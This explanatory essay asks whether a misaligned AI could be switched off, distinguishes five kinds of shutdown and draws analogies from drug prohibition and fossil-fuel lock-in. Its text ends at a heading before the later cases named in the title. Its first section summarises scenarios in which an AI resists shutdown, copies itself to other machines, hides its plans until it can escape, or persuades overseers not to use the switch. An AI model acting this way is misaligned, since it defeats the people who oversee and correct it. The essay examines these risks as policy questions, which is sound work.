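# Could a dangerous AI simply be switched off? Lessons from drugs, fossil fuels, leaded petrol, asbestos and radium paint

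## What would it mean to switch off a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers warn that a capable enough one could do enormous harm, or even take control of the future away from people. A common reply is that people build these systems, own the machines and pay for the electricity, so someone can switch off any system that turns out to be dangerous.

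The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems to keep the technical means to shut them down. In September Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested that such switches might have to be mandatory. That month Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), asked researchers why nobody had simply built one. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, answered that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

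"Switching off an AI" can mean at least five different things, and some require the consent of far more people than others do.

### Models, weights and instances

A model is a trained AI system, such as the ones behind chatbots. Training is a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs its tasks well. The finished numbers, called weights, fit in a file that a computer can copy like any other. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Each running copy is an instance, and a popular model runs as many instances at once, in several data centres, for different customers.

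Stopping every instance of a model does not destroy it. The weights stay on disk, and anyone with access to them can start the model again. Developers of most frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) keep the weights on servers that they or their partners control, and sell only the use of the model. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot control those copies.

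Misalignment concerns an AI's aims, so an AI that only makes mistakes is not misaligned. The House bill calls a similar idea "loss of control", which it defines as a system pursuing, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

### Five acts under one name

The smallest step is to stop a single instance. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, said in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on its own, can deny it the computing power it needs. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall the same thing, "You literally unplug a cable." This is easy because the person who wants the instance stopped also controls the machine, so they don't have to ask a competitor, a court or a foreign government, and few other people lose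 anything.

Withdrawing a model goes further. The developer stops all the instances it runs and refuses new requests, but keeps the weights. Companies do this routinely when a newer model replaces an older one. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after release because Twitter users had learned to make it produce offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a late-2023 essay, recounts the episode and lists what fully withdrawing OpenAI's GPT-4 would have involved at the time. OpenAI would have had to stop ChatGPT and several separate interfaces for business customers, perhaps dozens of systems across its data centres. Microsoft would have had to stop its own GPT-4 services, and both companies probably had uncatalogued experimental copies.

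Deleting the weights would make a shutdown permanent only if no other copy survived on a backup or with a business partner or thief. Dahlgren, in *Just switch it off*, takes the phrase to mean deletion, and grants that deleting files is easy enough. Deletion also destroys evidence. The House of Representatives bill would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, presumably so that investigators can study them. A "shutdown" in that bill is therefore a withdrawal in the sense used here. The bill also provides for gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving an operation that relies on it to an earlier version.

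A developer could also halt every instance of every model it runs, including those its own engineers use. It might want to do so if the fault lay in a training method that several models share, or if nobody could tell which model was responsible. The developer would have to repeat the technical work of a withdrawal for each model. It would be closed for business for as long as the halt lasted, and its customers would have no earlier version to fall back on.

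Ending a class of AI worldwide, such as every model above some level of capability, is harder to arrange because, as Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research pointed out in the NDTV article, no single person controls AI as a whole. Vermeer called a global cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do". Governments would have to agree on what belongs to the class, ban it, check on one another and keep developers from training replacements, even though each could gain by continuing while the others stopped. This would be a political act, more like an arms treaty than a technical repair. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The objection in Hale's headline is that superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person) would still arrive from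 the United States. Whether or not that is a good reason to reject a kill switch, a government can stop only what runs on its own soil and needs other countries' cooperation for the rest.

### The argument in premises

People who say "just unplug it" seldom spell the argument out. It needs five premises:

1. Someone notices the danger while there is still time to act.
2. Someone has the authority to order a shutdown.
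3. The people with that authority are willing to bear the cost.
4. They can reach every copy.
5. The AI does not prevent them.

If all five hold, people can end the danger, but any one can fail while the other four hold. A model can behave well in every test and do harm only later. Engineers who see the danger may not control the servers. A chief executive who does may decide that a shutdown would lose too much revenue, or that the evidence is too weak. A company may stop all its own instances while a stolen copy runs elsewhere. A system with access to its own controls may disable them.

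Because the argument needs every premise, modest doubts about each one add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9 to the power of five, or about 59 per cent. The true figure could be much higher for a chatbot in one company's data centre and much lower for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This calculation is also for a single attempt. If the harm builds slowly, people who fail the first time can try again, so their overall chance of success is higher.

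What counts as success also depends on the kind of shutdown. "Every copy" may mean one process on one server, or every computer in the world that holds a certain file. Much of the disagreement seems to come from this. People who think a dangerous AI could simply be switched off tend to picture one company stopping one system, while those who doubt it tend to picture a worldwide ban or a system that has already escaped.

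### The case for the plug

The defenders have a good case for the kind of system they picture. A frontier model runs on racks of specialised chips, in buildings that need a grid connection, cooling, spare parts and technicians. People supply all of these and can stop supplying them. Vermeer told Hall that much of what anyone might want to do requires being in the physical world. He thought local interventions could be enough for the incidents so far.

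Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, thinks an emergency shutdown of a centralised AI system is possible, both in theory and in practice, if the system stays entirely under its operator's control. He is less sure about cases where people have given AI programs permission to act on other software, files and machines.

Engineers could also make the off switch harder to defeat than it is today. Nitzberg suggested designing every data-centre chip to stop working unless it receives a keep-alive signal from the authorities each minute. To keep running, a system would then have to forge that signal instead of just blocking an order to stop.

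Companies also have practice in shutting down AI systems. They routinely retire models, and Microsoft took less than a day to decide to withdraw its chatbot Tay. On this view, a dangerous AI is a faulty product whose owner knows where it is and how to stop it.

### The case against relying on it

In the FAQ appendix of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety respond to the argument that a dangerous AI could simply be unplugged. They first argue that there may be very little time to prevent a danger once it is recognised, as when someone detects a gas leak in a rocket about to explode, or when a virus is already rampant in a population.

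They also argue that dependence on AI could eventually make a shutdown impossible as well as disruptive. A useful AI could become, like the internet, an essential part of daily life with no simple off-switch. It might manage energy grids or hold practical knowledge that is hard to replace, and people who have delegated a task for long enough lose the skill to take it back.

Some people would also resist switching off the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that nobody can permanently shut down all illegal websites, or Bitcoin (a digital currency run by a network of computers with no central operator), because many people have an interest in keeping them running. Devoted users of an AI could resist restrictions in the same way. Others might argue that AIs have rights, and switching one off could come to look like murder. If a malicious group controls an AI, nobody outside the group has an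 off-switch for it.

Some of these comparisons are stronger than others. The police do close individual illegal websites, but the class as a whole survives. Bitcoin has no operator whom a government could order to stop, whereas a model whose weights sit on one company's servers does. Both examples are good evidence about ending a class of AI, and about open-weight models, but they provide little evidence about withdrawing a single closed model. The point about dependence is harder to dismiss, because it applies even to a model that one company could stop quickly.

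Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that there are ways to deactivate individual AIs but no off-switch for AI development as a whole, and they want states to create an international one. They see some hope for this because frontier developers need high-end chips, which governments could track much as they track uranium, and only a few actors can afford enough of them.

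Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023) after the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office invited him to discuss AI. One of the staff's main questions was whether people could just unplug an AI if it got too dangerous. Sourbut left aside whether an AI would have a motive to resist, and identified six properties that make systems hard to stop, in nature and society as well as in computing.

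| Property | Why it makes a system hard to stop | One of Sourbut's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapidity | It gains power faster than people can react | Flash floods |
| Imperceptibility | People do not see its power, or its harmful ends, until too late | Coups that involve treachery |
| Robustness | It keeps going when one part fails | Decentralised insurgencies |
| Dependence | Stopping it would damage other things people value | Large banks |
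| Defence | It can act against those who try to stop it, or deter them | Dangerous animals |
| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows | Invasive species |

The properties come in degrees, and Sourbut stresses that a system does not need all six; enough of any one may suffice. They match the premises fairly well. Rapidity and imperceptibility can keep people from noticing in time, dependence can make them less willing to switch the system off, robustness and expansionism make copies hard to reach, and defence means the system itself interferes. None of the six corresponds to authority. Sourbut raises that as a counterquestion, asking who the "we" is that intends to do the unplugging, and says that he has not developed it far.

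His remarks on robustness draw on his work as a software engineer. Engineers regard a single point of failure as a devastating design flaw, and they plan for someone cutting a machine's power, deliberately or not. Ordinary competent engineering, with no bad intent, could therefore cause much of the difficulty of unplugging an AI. Developers also connect models to the internet to make them more useful, and a powerful enough system could use that connection to distribute copies of itself. Turning off the original would then achieve little.

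The need for chips counts against this last worry, since a large model cannot run on just any computer. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggests that an escaped AI might get around this by finding refuge in a rogue state's data centre or by working out how to run smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. The supplement's larger claim is that an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until such an escape was possible. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told CNN he thinks such an AI could even talk the people in charge of the switch out of using it, according to Business Today's *A kill switch won't save us from rogue AI*. These scenarios all assume abilities well beyond those a chatbot needs, and only evidence about AI systems can show how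 close those abilities are.

### Would people use the switch?

People may be unwilling to switch off even an AI of quite ordinary abilities. Sourbut expected the first practical obstacles to come from emotional and economic dependence. Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown would lose them money and their place in the competition. Papernot expects shutdowns to become more disruptive as businesses and public institutions build AI into their work, because cutting off the computing power would also stop all the legitimate uses.

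*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* adds two reasons for hesitation. First, the losses from a shutdown fall on particular people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, who know they would lose out and will complain, while the benefit is a lower chance of some unknown disaster, spread over everyone on Earth. Second, a successful shutdown leaves no proof that it was needed. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, no explosion would have shown that the engineers who warned about the cold were right.

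The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. One reader objected in a comment that the board lost because it never gave a convincing reason, and that people would accept a shutdown if they were given one. The case cannot settle this, because it concerned a manager rather than a machine and nobody outside the board knew how strong its reasons were.

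No society has yet had to give up an AI that it depended on, so the history of AI offers little evidence about whether a society would accept the losses that stopping would bring. Better evidence has to come from how societies have handled the same choice with other products. They have banned drugs that people went on taking, and kept burning fossil fuels long after scientists explained the harm. They have also taken lead out of petrol, stopped using asbestos in many countries, and given up radium paint. Those cases left records of who knew about the danger, who stood to lose from stopping, and how long it took before anyone acted.

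## Why have bans not ended the use of drugs?

Governments have banned drugs for more than a century and still work hard to enforce the bans. Police and courts dealt with an estimated 5.9 million people for criminal drug offences in 2024, and about two thirds of the cases concerned use or possession (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2026). Yet more people take drugs now than ever before. If a government could end the use of a product just by deciding to, drugs should have been among the first products to disappear.

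Most bans make a product scarcer and more expensive, and some people give it up or never start. But the higher price also undermines the ban.

### What happens after a ban

When a government bans the production and sale of a product that millions of people buy, most companies obey because they have licences, bank accounts and buildings to lose. Legal supply stops, but demand falls by much less, so buyers compete for whatever remains and the price rises. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that argues against bans, accepts that making a product harder to supply raises its price and leads people to buy less of it.

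But when most people obey a ban, the higher price makes breaking it more profitable for everyone else. Illegal sellers have to pay bribes, find hiding places and risk prison, but they keep whatever money is left over. Afghan opium sold for less than $100 a kilogram before the Taliban, the country's rulers, banned poppy growing in 2022. In 2026 it fetched about $500, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Opium Production Rises Fivefold in 2026, UNODC* (2026). In 2023 a hectare of poppy brought in about $10,000 and a hectare of wheat $770, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov’t ban* (2026).

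Production then moves to where enforcement is weak. Growers in another country receive the higher price without the extra risk. In Myanmar, opium prices more than doubled after 2020 even though farmers were producing more. UNODC linked the price rise to the collapse in Afghan supply. Smugglers also change routes. In 2024 cocaine traffickers shifted from the big North Sea ports to smaller ones further south, according to *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe.

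Sellers may also switch to stronger products. A smuggler runs much the same risk with a litre of beer as with a litre of whisky, but the whisky is worth far more. Critics of bans use the term "iron law of prohibition" for the idea that stricter enforcement favours stronger drugs.

Once the market has adjusted to a ban, people use less of the drug than before, but more than the government intended. The size of the drop depends mainly on how willing buyers are to pay higher prices and how easily new sellers can replace those sent to prison.

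### Alcohol in the United States, 1920 to 1933

From January 1920 until its repeal in December 1933, a constitutional amendment prohibited Americans from making, transporting or selling alcoholic drinks, though not from drinking them. Nobody kept accounts of the illegal sales, so economists have had to estimate alcohol consumption from the damage that drinking does.

The best-known attempt to estimate drinking during Prohibition is Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991). They used statistics on mortality, mental health and crime, including deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver, often from heavy drinking) and arrests for drunkenness. They measured how closely each series followed consumption in years with official sales figures, then used that relationship to estimate consumption in years without them.

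They found that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then climbed back to between 60 and 70 per cent within several years. It barely changed just after repeal, and took roughly another decade to return to its old level. That slow recovery doesn't quite fit either side's argument. If the law was still holding drinking down by a third in 1933, we would expect a jump when it ended. Perhaps the law had lost most of its effect by then and the Depression was keeping drinking down, or perhaps Prohibition had changed habits that took years to change back.

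All these measures have faults. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people stop drinking, because a damaged liver can partly recover, but heavy drinking takes years to cause new cases. Cirrhosis deaths are therefore slow to reflect a rebound in drinking, which could make Prohibition look more effective than it was. Arrests also depend on how strictly the police enforce the law. Bootleg alcohol was sometimes poisonous, so deaths from drink could rise even while people drank less.

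The effect of national Prohibition is also hard to separate from what came before it, because many states had already gone dry and cirrhosis was already declining. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills, 2004) used death rates from individual states to separate these influences. It found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent and that the state bans had very little effect. This points to a smaller effect than the 1991 estimate, but does not flatly contradict it, because that estimate was for consumption rather than cirrhosis.

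Even the rise in price is in doubt. The 1991 paper used prices about three times as high as before Prohibition. If people drank 65 per cent of the old amount at three times the price, they spent 1.95 times as much on alcohol, nearly all of it with criminals. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, later suggested that prices may not have risen much, since bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations. If so, the usual account, in which a ban cuts use by raising prices, does not apply, and any fall in drinking must have come from something else, such as the closing of saloons or respect for the law.

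The estimates differ on how much less Americans drank, but none of them has the country close to giving up alcohol.

### The illegal drug market now

An estimated 331 million people used a drug in 2024, 34 per cent more than in 2014, according to UNODC's *List of findings* from its World Drug Report 2026. Part of the rise is population growth, but the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used drugs also rose, from 5.2 to 6.2 per cent, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026).

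Most of these people, 256 million, used cannabis, which Canada and many American states now allow, so the total is not a reliable measure of how well bans work. Cocaine is a better test, because almost every country forbids it and enforces the ban. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts output in 2024 at a record 4,100 tons (range 3,800 to 4,700), more than four times the figure for 2014. Farmers grew coca on 385,100 hectares, almost three times the area in 2014. The area grew by only 2 per cent in 2024, but each hectare now yields more cocaine.

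Police have also been seizing more cocaine. Seizures have risen with production since 2005, and UNODC puts the correlation between them at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. If seizures only keep pace with production, the amount that gets through still grows. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* estimates that the supply available for consumption could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, although the number of consumers grew more slowly. Wholesale prices have recently fallen in several transit countries, when a ban that was reducing supply should have raised them.

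Enforcement has also encouraged chemists to look for substances that the law does not yet cover. UNODC counted 755 new psychoactive substances on the world market in 2024, 118 of them for the first time. The International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network that campaigns against punitive drug laws, takes all this as proof that such laws have failed. Its *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) describes the market as "resilient, adaptable and profitable as ever".

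The campaigners are right that the market adapts well, but the totals do not measure how many people would take drugs if shops sold them. About 63 million people used opioids without medical need in 2024, while about 1.2 billion use tobacco. Opioids and tobacco differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the gap is so large that it is hard to believe the law has no effect.

### Methaqualone

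Methaqualone is a sedative that American doctors began prescribing in the 1960s under the brand name Quaalude. By around 1980 it was one of the most popular illegal drugs in the United States. Traffickers, many of them in Colombia, bought the powder from pharmaceutical factories in Europe and Asia, pressed it into counterfeit tablets and smuggled them into the country.

Gene Haislip, an official at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, noticed that few factories made the powder. Instead of chasing dealers, he and his colleagues asked the governments of the producing countries to stop the trade, and one after another they agreed. In 1984 Congress also ended the drug's legal use in the United States. Within a few years the drug had largely disappeared from American streets.

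Several things made methaqualone easier to stop than cocaine. Amateurs could not easily make it. The factories belonged to legal companies, so governments could find them, and the companies sold many other medicines and had reputations to protect. Users could turn to other sedatives, some of which their doctors would prescribe. Even so, illegal laboratories kept supplying methaqualone in South Africa, where people know it as Mandrax and smoke it with cannabis.

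Haislip then tried the same approach on methamphetamine, but legitimate demand for the ingredients kept it from working. Producers relied at the time on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which also came from a small number of factories. But ordinary cold remedies with millions of customers contained these chemicals too, and drug companies lobbied against tight controls. The law that Congress passed in 1988 exempted the finished medicines, so traffickers bought those. When governments eventually restricted the medicines too, large producers switched to other chemicals. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that seizures now suggest methamphetamine production is growing by 13 per cent a year.

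### The Afghan opium ban

Opium had such a weak point because most of the world's growers lived under one government. This made a ban feasible even though anyone with a field and some seed can grow the crop, and hundreds of thousands of Afghan farmers and labourers lived off it before the ban. Afghanistan produced about 80 per cent of the world's illegal opium until 2022, according to KabulNow (2026), and the Taliban were able and willing to destroy fields.

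Few drug policies have cut supply as much as the ban the Taliban announced in April 2022. The area under poppy fell by 95 per cent in the 2023 season, according to the UN Information Service (2024). UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) gives 232,000 hectares for 2022, 12,800 for 2024 and 10,200 for 2025, when drought also contributed. Afghan opium output fell from 6,200 tons in 2022 to 296 in 2025. Other countries made up only part of the difference. Myanmar became the largest producer, but world production in 2025 was still more than 70 per cent below 2022, according to UNODC's *Global Opium Cultivation and Production*.

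The number of people using opiates (opium, heroin and the like) has stayed about the same for five years, and their share of the population fell only from 0.61 per cent in 2020 to 0.57 per cent in 2024. Before the ban, traffickers had built up large stocks, which UNODC thought might last until the end of 2026. Other drugs may also be filling the gap. Seizures of pharmaceutical opioids were almost 130 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2020. In Afghanistan, more men now seek treatment for problems with pharmaceutical opioids and tranquillisers than with opiates, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a ‘turning point’, says UNODC*. UNODC fears a permanent shift towards synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, which are made without poppies.

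In 2026, the area planted with opium poppy in Afghanistan rose to more than 43,000 hectares and opium production to almost 1,500 tons, about five times the previous year's, according to Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026), published by the Afghanistan Analysts Network. Good rain helped raise the average yield from 29 to about 34 kilograms a hectare, according to ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio* (2026), but most of the extra opium came from new planting. Cultivation was once centred on the south-west, but about three quarters of it is now in the north-east, especially the mountain province of Badakhshan. Farmers hid small plots among cereals or behind walls and staggered their planting so that inspectors would miss some of it. Some Afghans have gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy.

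Bjelica's colleagues interviewed farmers, who described debt, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. The farmers said the ban had taken away their income and put nothing in its place. When officials destroyed fields in Badakhshan in May and June, local people protested, and several people died.

The Taliban dispute UNODC's estimate and told the agency that the true area is close to half as large, because it had not subtracted the fields they cleared. UNODC replied that its calculations already allow for this. It relies heavily on satellite images because it cannot survey systematically on the ground, and it could not verify the 22,000 hectares that the Taliban reported clearing. UNODC also thinks it is too early to tell whether the rise is temporary, according to Associated Press' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). Even by UNODC's estimate, the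 area planted in 2026 is less than a fifth of the area planted in 2022.

The ban has so far prevented most of the crop from being planted for four years, which is much more than sceptics of drug bans would have predicted. It has also required a government willing to impoverish its own farmers every year. The Taliban achieved a similar cut in 2001, after banning the crop in 2000, but farmers resumed growing it as soon as the Taliban lost power.

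### Tobacco without a ban

Smoking has declined for decades in countries where any adult can buy cigarettes. In the United States about 42 per cent of adults smoked in 1965, and about 11 per cent did in 2023. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in October 2025 that the share of adults worldwide who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to 19.5 per cent in 2024. Because the population grew, the number of users fell much less, from 1.38 billion to about 1.2 billion.

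WHO credits a combination of high taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free public places, health warnings and help for people who want to quit. Most countries have promised to adopt these measures under a 2003 treaty. WHO considers taxes the most effective. It usually estimates that a 10 per cent price rise cuts consumption by about 4 per cent in rich countries and 5 per cent in poorer ones.

A tax raises the price, as a ban does, but the extra money goes to the treasury instead of to smugglers. Because the sellers are legal companies, a government can also tell them what to print on the packet and where they may advertise, which it can't do with cocaine dealers. These advantages shrink if the tax gets too high. Australia has some of the world's most expensive cigarettes, and gangs there sell untaxed ones and have firebombed rival shops.

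Bhutan outlawed tobacco sales in 2004, but smokers turned to supplies from across the Indian border. The government allowed sales again in 2020, partly because it feared that smugglers would bring in Covid.

A newer idea is to ban tobacco sales only to people born after a certain date, so that current adult smokers keep a legal supply and the legal market ends over a lifetime. New Zealand passed such a law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before the birth-date rule took effect. Since November 2025 the Maldives has banned sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards. In Britain, the House of Commons voted in March 2025 for a similar rule covering everyone born from 2009 onwards. These laws try to stop demand before it forms. It will take years to tell whether they work, and New Zealand's repeal suggests that a change of government may threaten them as much as the black market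 does.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In these cases, bans reduced the supply or use of a product more often than they ended it. They worked best where a few factories or a single government controlled users' access to the product, and worst where anyone could enter the trade. Cuts in supply lasted longer when users could get a substitute. This would be bad news for people who want to be able to stop a dangerous AI if others still wanted the AI after hearing the warnings and someone could keep supplying it cheaply.

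The first assumption is weaker than it looks. Heroin users want the effect of the substance that does the harm, whereas people who use a misaligned AI want its help with a letter or a program, not the aims that make it dangerous. If a safer model can do the same work, they should lose little by giving up the dangerous one. But they will switch only if they believe the warning and care about a risk that falls mostly on other people.

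Some AI systems are cheap to produce, as many drugs are, but others are not. A bootlegger needed little more than sugar, yeast and a still. Frontier models need specialised chips that very few manufacturers make, so in that respect frontier AI is more like methaqualone than moonshine. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the model may be harder to stop than any drug, because running it does not use up the weights, whereas traffickers need new harvests to replace the opium people consume.

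The comparison with AI does not depend on addiction, although some users do become emotionally attached to chatbots. Most of the people who drank during Prohibition were not alcoholics, and the Afghan farmers who went back to growing poppies did so because they needed money. A company that has rebuilt its work around a particular model would have a similar reason to keep it running.

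## Why has the world not stopped burning fossil fuels?

Drug sellers stay in business partly by hiding from governments, but coal, oil and gas companies operate openly. They hold licences and pay taxes, and a government can find every mine, well and power station on its territory. Governments also know that these fuels do harm. Burning them releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat, and some of it stays in the air for centuries. The year 2024 was the first to average more than 1.5 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

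The world could not safely stop burning fossil fuels all at once. They heat homes, move nearly all ships and aircraft, and are used to make most of the world's steel and fertiliser. A government that closed every mine and well tomorrow would soon face blackouts and hunger, so serious proposals call for phasing fossil fuels out over decades. But governments signed their first climate treaty in 1992, and the world burns far more coal, oil and gas now than it did then.

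### How much the world still burns

Fossil fuels made up 86.2 per cent of the world's energy supply in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. The figure comes from the annual review of the Energy Institute, a professional body in London. It is the lowest share on record, but only about five percentage points below the 91 per cent recorded in 1986.

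The exact fossil share of energy depends on how energy is counted. According to *Fossil Fuels Still Dominate Despite Renewable Growth* (2025), the Energy Institute replaced its older measure with one called total energy supply in 2025. The new measure counts all the energy in the coal a power station burns, including the large part lost as waste heat, but only the electricity a wind farm produces. Suppose a country gets 40 units of electricity from coal and 40 from wind, and its coal stations turn 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity. The stations burn 100 units of coal, so the fossil share is 100 out of 140, or 71 per cent. The older measure counted wind power as the fuel a power station would have needed to produce the same electricity, also 100 units, which makes the fossil share 50 per cent. By the older measure, fossil fuels supplied about 81.5 per cent of the world's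 energy in 2023.

Clean energy has so far mostly added to fossil fuels instead of replacing them. According to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), renewables other than hydropower grew by 3.3 exajoules in 2025, more than any other single source (the world's total energy supply is now just over 600 exajoules). Oil grew by 2.5, gas by 2.4 and coal by 1.1, for a total of 6.0. The consultancy Kearney, in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026 Summary version* (2026), sees a shift towards clean power that replaces fossil fuels. Kearney may be right about the direction, especially since the accounting understates solar and wind, but a year in which all three fossil fuels grew is weak evidence for such a shift.

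CO2 emissions from energy also rose in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in its *Global Energy Review 2026* that they grew by 0.4 per cent to a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes. The Energy Institute estimates growth of 1.1 per cent, according to BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026).

Emissions may fall slightly in 2026. The Global Carbon Budget, a yearly estimate by an international group of scientists, projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). The projection ranges from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions could still increase. Solar and wind power helped, but much of the expected fall is in oil, and the scientists think it is probably a short-lived response to the energy shock from the conflict in Iran. Emissions also fell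 after earlier shocks, but went back up each time. These shocks were the oil crises of the 1970s, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis and the pandemic, which brought the largest fall, 5.7 per cent in 2020.

### Lock-in

In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), the business scholar Gregory Unruh argued that industrial countries stayed with fossil fuels, even where cleaner technology seemed worth its cost, because equipment, institutions and habits build up around a technology with an early lead and make it harder to leave. In 1900 American factories built more steam and electric cars than petrol ones. Once petrol cars pulled ahead, mass production made them cheaper, which brought more buyers. Filling stations and mechanics then became more common, which made petrol cars attractive to still more people. A rival had to compete with the low prices and the network of services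 as well as with the engine.

The most visible part of lock-in is long-lived equipment. A coal power station can run for forty years or more. Its owner has already paid for the building and needs only to cover fuel and upkeep, whereas the owner of a new wind farm still has to recover the cost of construction. Wind can therefore be cheaper than new coal but not cheap enough to close an old coal station. Dan Tong and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Nature* that the power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers then in existence would emit about 658 billion tonnes of CO2 if they ran for their usual lifetimes. That alone was more than the world could emit and still have a good chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. For an even chance, the world can now emit only about 150 billion tonnes more, which is less than four years of emissions at the present rate.

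Supporting industries also make fossil fuels hard to replace. A petrol car is useful because refineries, tankers, filling stations and garages exist almost everywhere. Early buyers of electric cars had few places to charge them, and few companies wanted to build chargers for so few cars.

Governments also write rules that help keep the product in use. One of Unruh's examples is the American electricity industry, where regulators let local monopolies earn a return on what they built. This encouraged the companies to build more power stations and sell more electricity, which justified further building. Other rules protect investments against changes in policy. After the Netherlands passed a law to end coal power by 2030, the German company RWE used an investment treaty to claim about €1.4 billion in compensation. RWE later dropped the case, but the prospect of such claims gives governments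 another reason to delay a phase-out.

Habits are harder to see because people rarely think of them as choices about fuel. A family that has bought a house thirty kilometres from work, in a suburb without trains, will keep driving when petrol prices rise, and will be angry with whoever raised them. Politicians know this, and when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies in 2026, the Indian and Japanese governments kept road-fuel prices fixed. According to CSIRO, this is why road transport emissions in those countries did not drop.

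Lock-in better explains why the move away from fossil fuels is slow than why it would never happen. The same feedback can help a new technology once it is used widely enough. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s as factories made more of them. Norway's government taxed petrol cars heavily and spared electric ones. Electric cars there rose from almost none of new car sales in 2010 to more than nine in ten in 2025, though Norway still exports oil and gas.

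### Why each country waits for the others

A country that burns less fossil fuel pays most of the cost, while the whole world shares the benefit. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does best for itself by not contributing, although all would be better off if everyone did.

Suppose two equal countries, A and B, can each cut their emissions at a cost of $6 billion. Each cut prevents $8 billion of climate damage, $4 billion in each country. The table shows each country's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with neither cutting.

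| | B cuts | B keeps burning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cuts** | A +2, B +2 | A −2, B +4 |
| **A keeps burning** | A +4, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting too and 4 by burning. If B burns, A loses 2 by cutting and gets 0 by burning. A is better off burning whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both burn and get 0, when they could both have cut and got 2. With nearly 200 countries instead of two, a country that cuts usually gets a much smaller share of the benefit of its cuts.

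The United States Senate made the point in 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that demanded cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the heads of leading AI companies in a similar bind in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*: two of them want to stop, but only if everyone else does.)

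In the same example, cheaper cuts or a penalty for burning might lead both countries to cut. If cleaner technology lowers the cost of a cut from 6 to 3, a country gains 1 by cutting alone, so it is better off cutting whatever the other does. Suppose instead that burning brings a penalty of 3. If B cuts, A gets 1 by burning and 2 by cutting. If B burns, A loses 3 by burning and 2 by cutting. The European Union has tried something like this penalty since January 2026, with a charge on the emissions from producing imported steel, cement and some other goods.

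The real problem is worse than the table shows. The people who pay for emissions cuts are alive now, while many of those who benefit are not yet born. Countries are also unequal, and the average American causes more than six times the CO2 emissions of the average Indian. Indian governments have long argued that rich countries grew rich by burning fossil fuels and cannot fairly ask others to stay poor. This is probably the best argument for continuing to burn fossil fuels, at least for a time. CSIRO reports that India's emissions are likely to rise by 4.4 per cent in 2026, and part of that rise comes from people getting electricity and transport that Europeans have had for generations. The argument is a much weaker excuse for rich countries, which have the money to change.

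### What the oil companies knew

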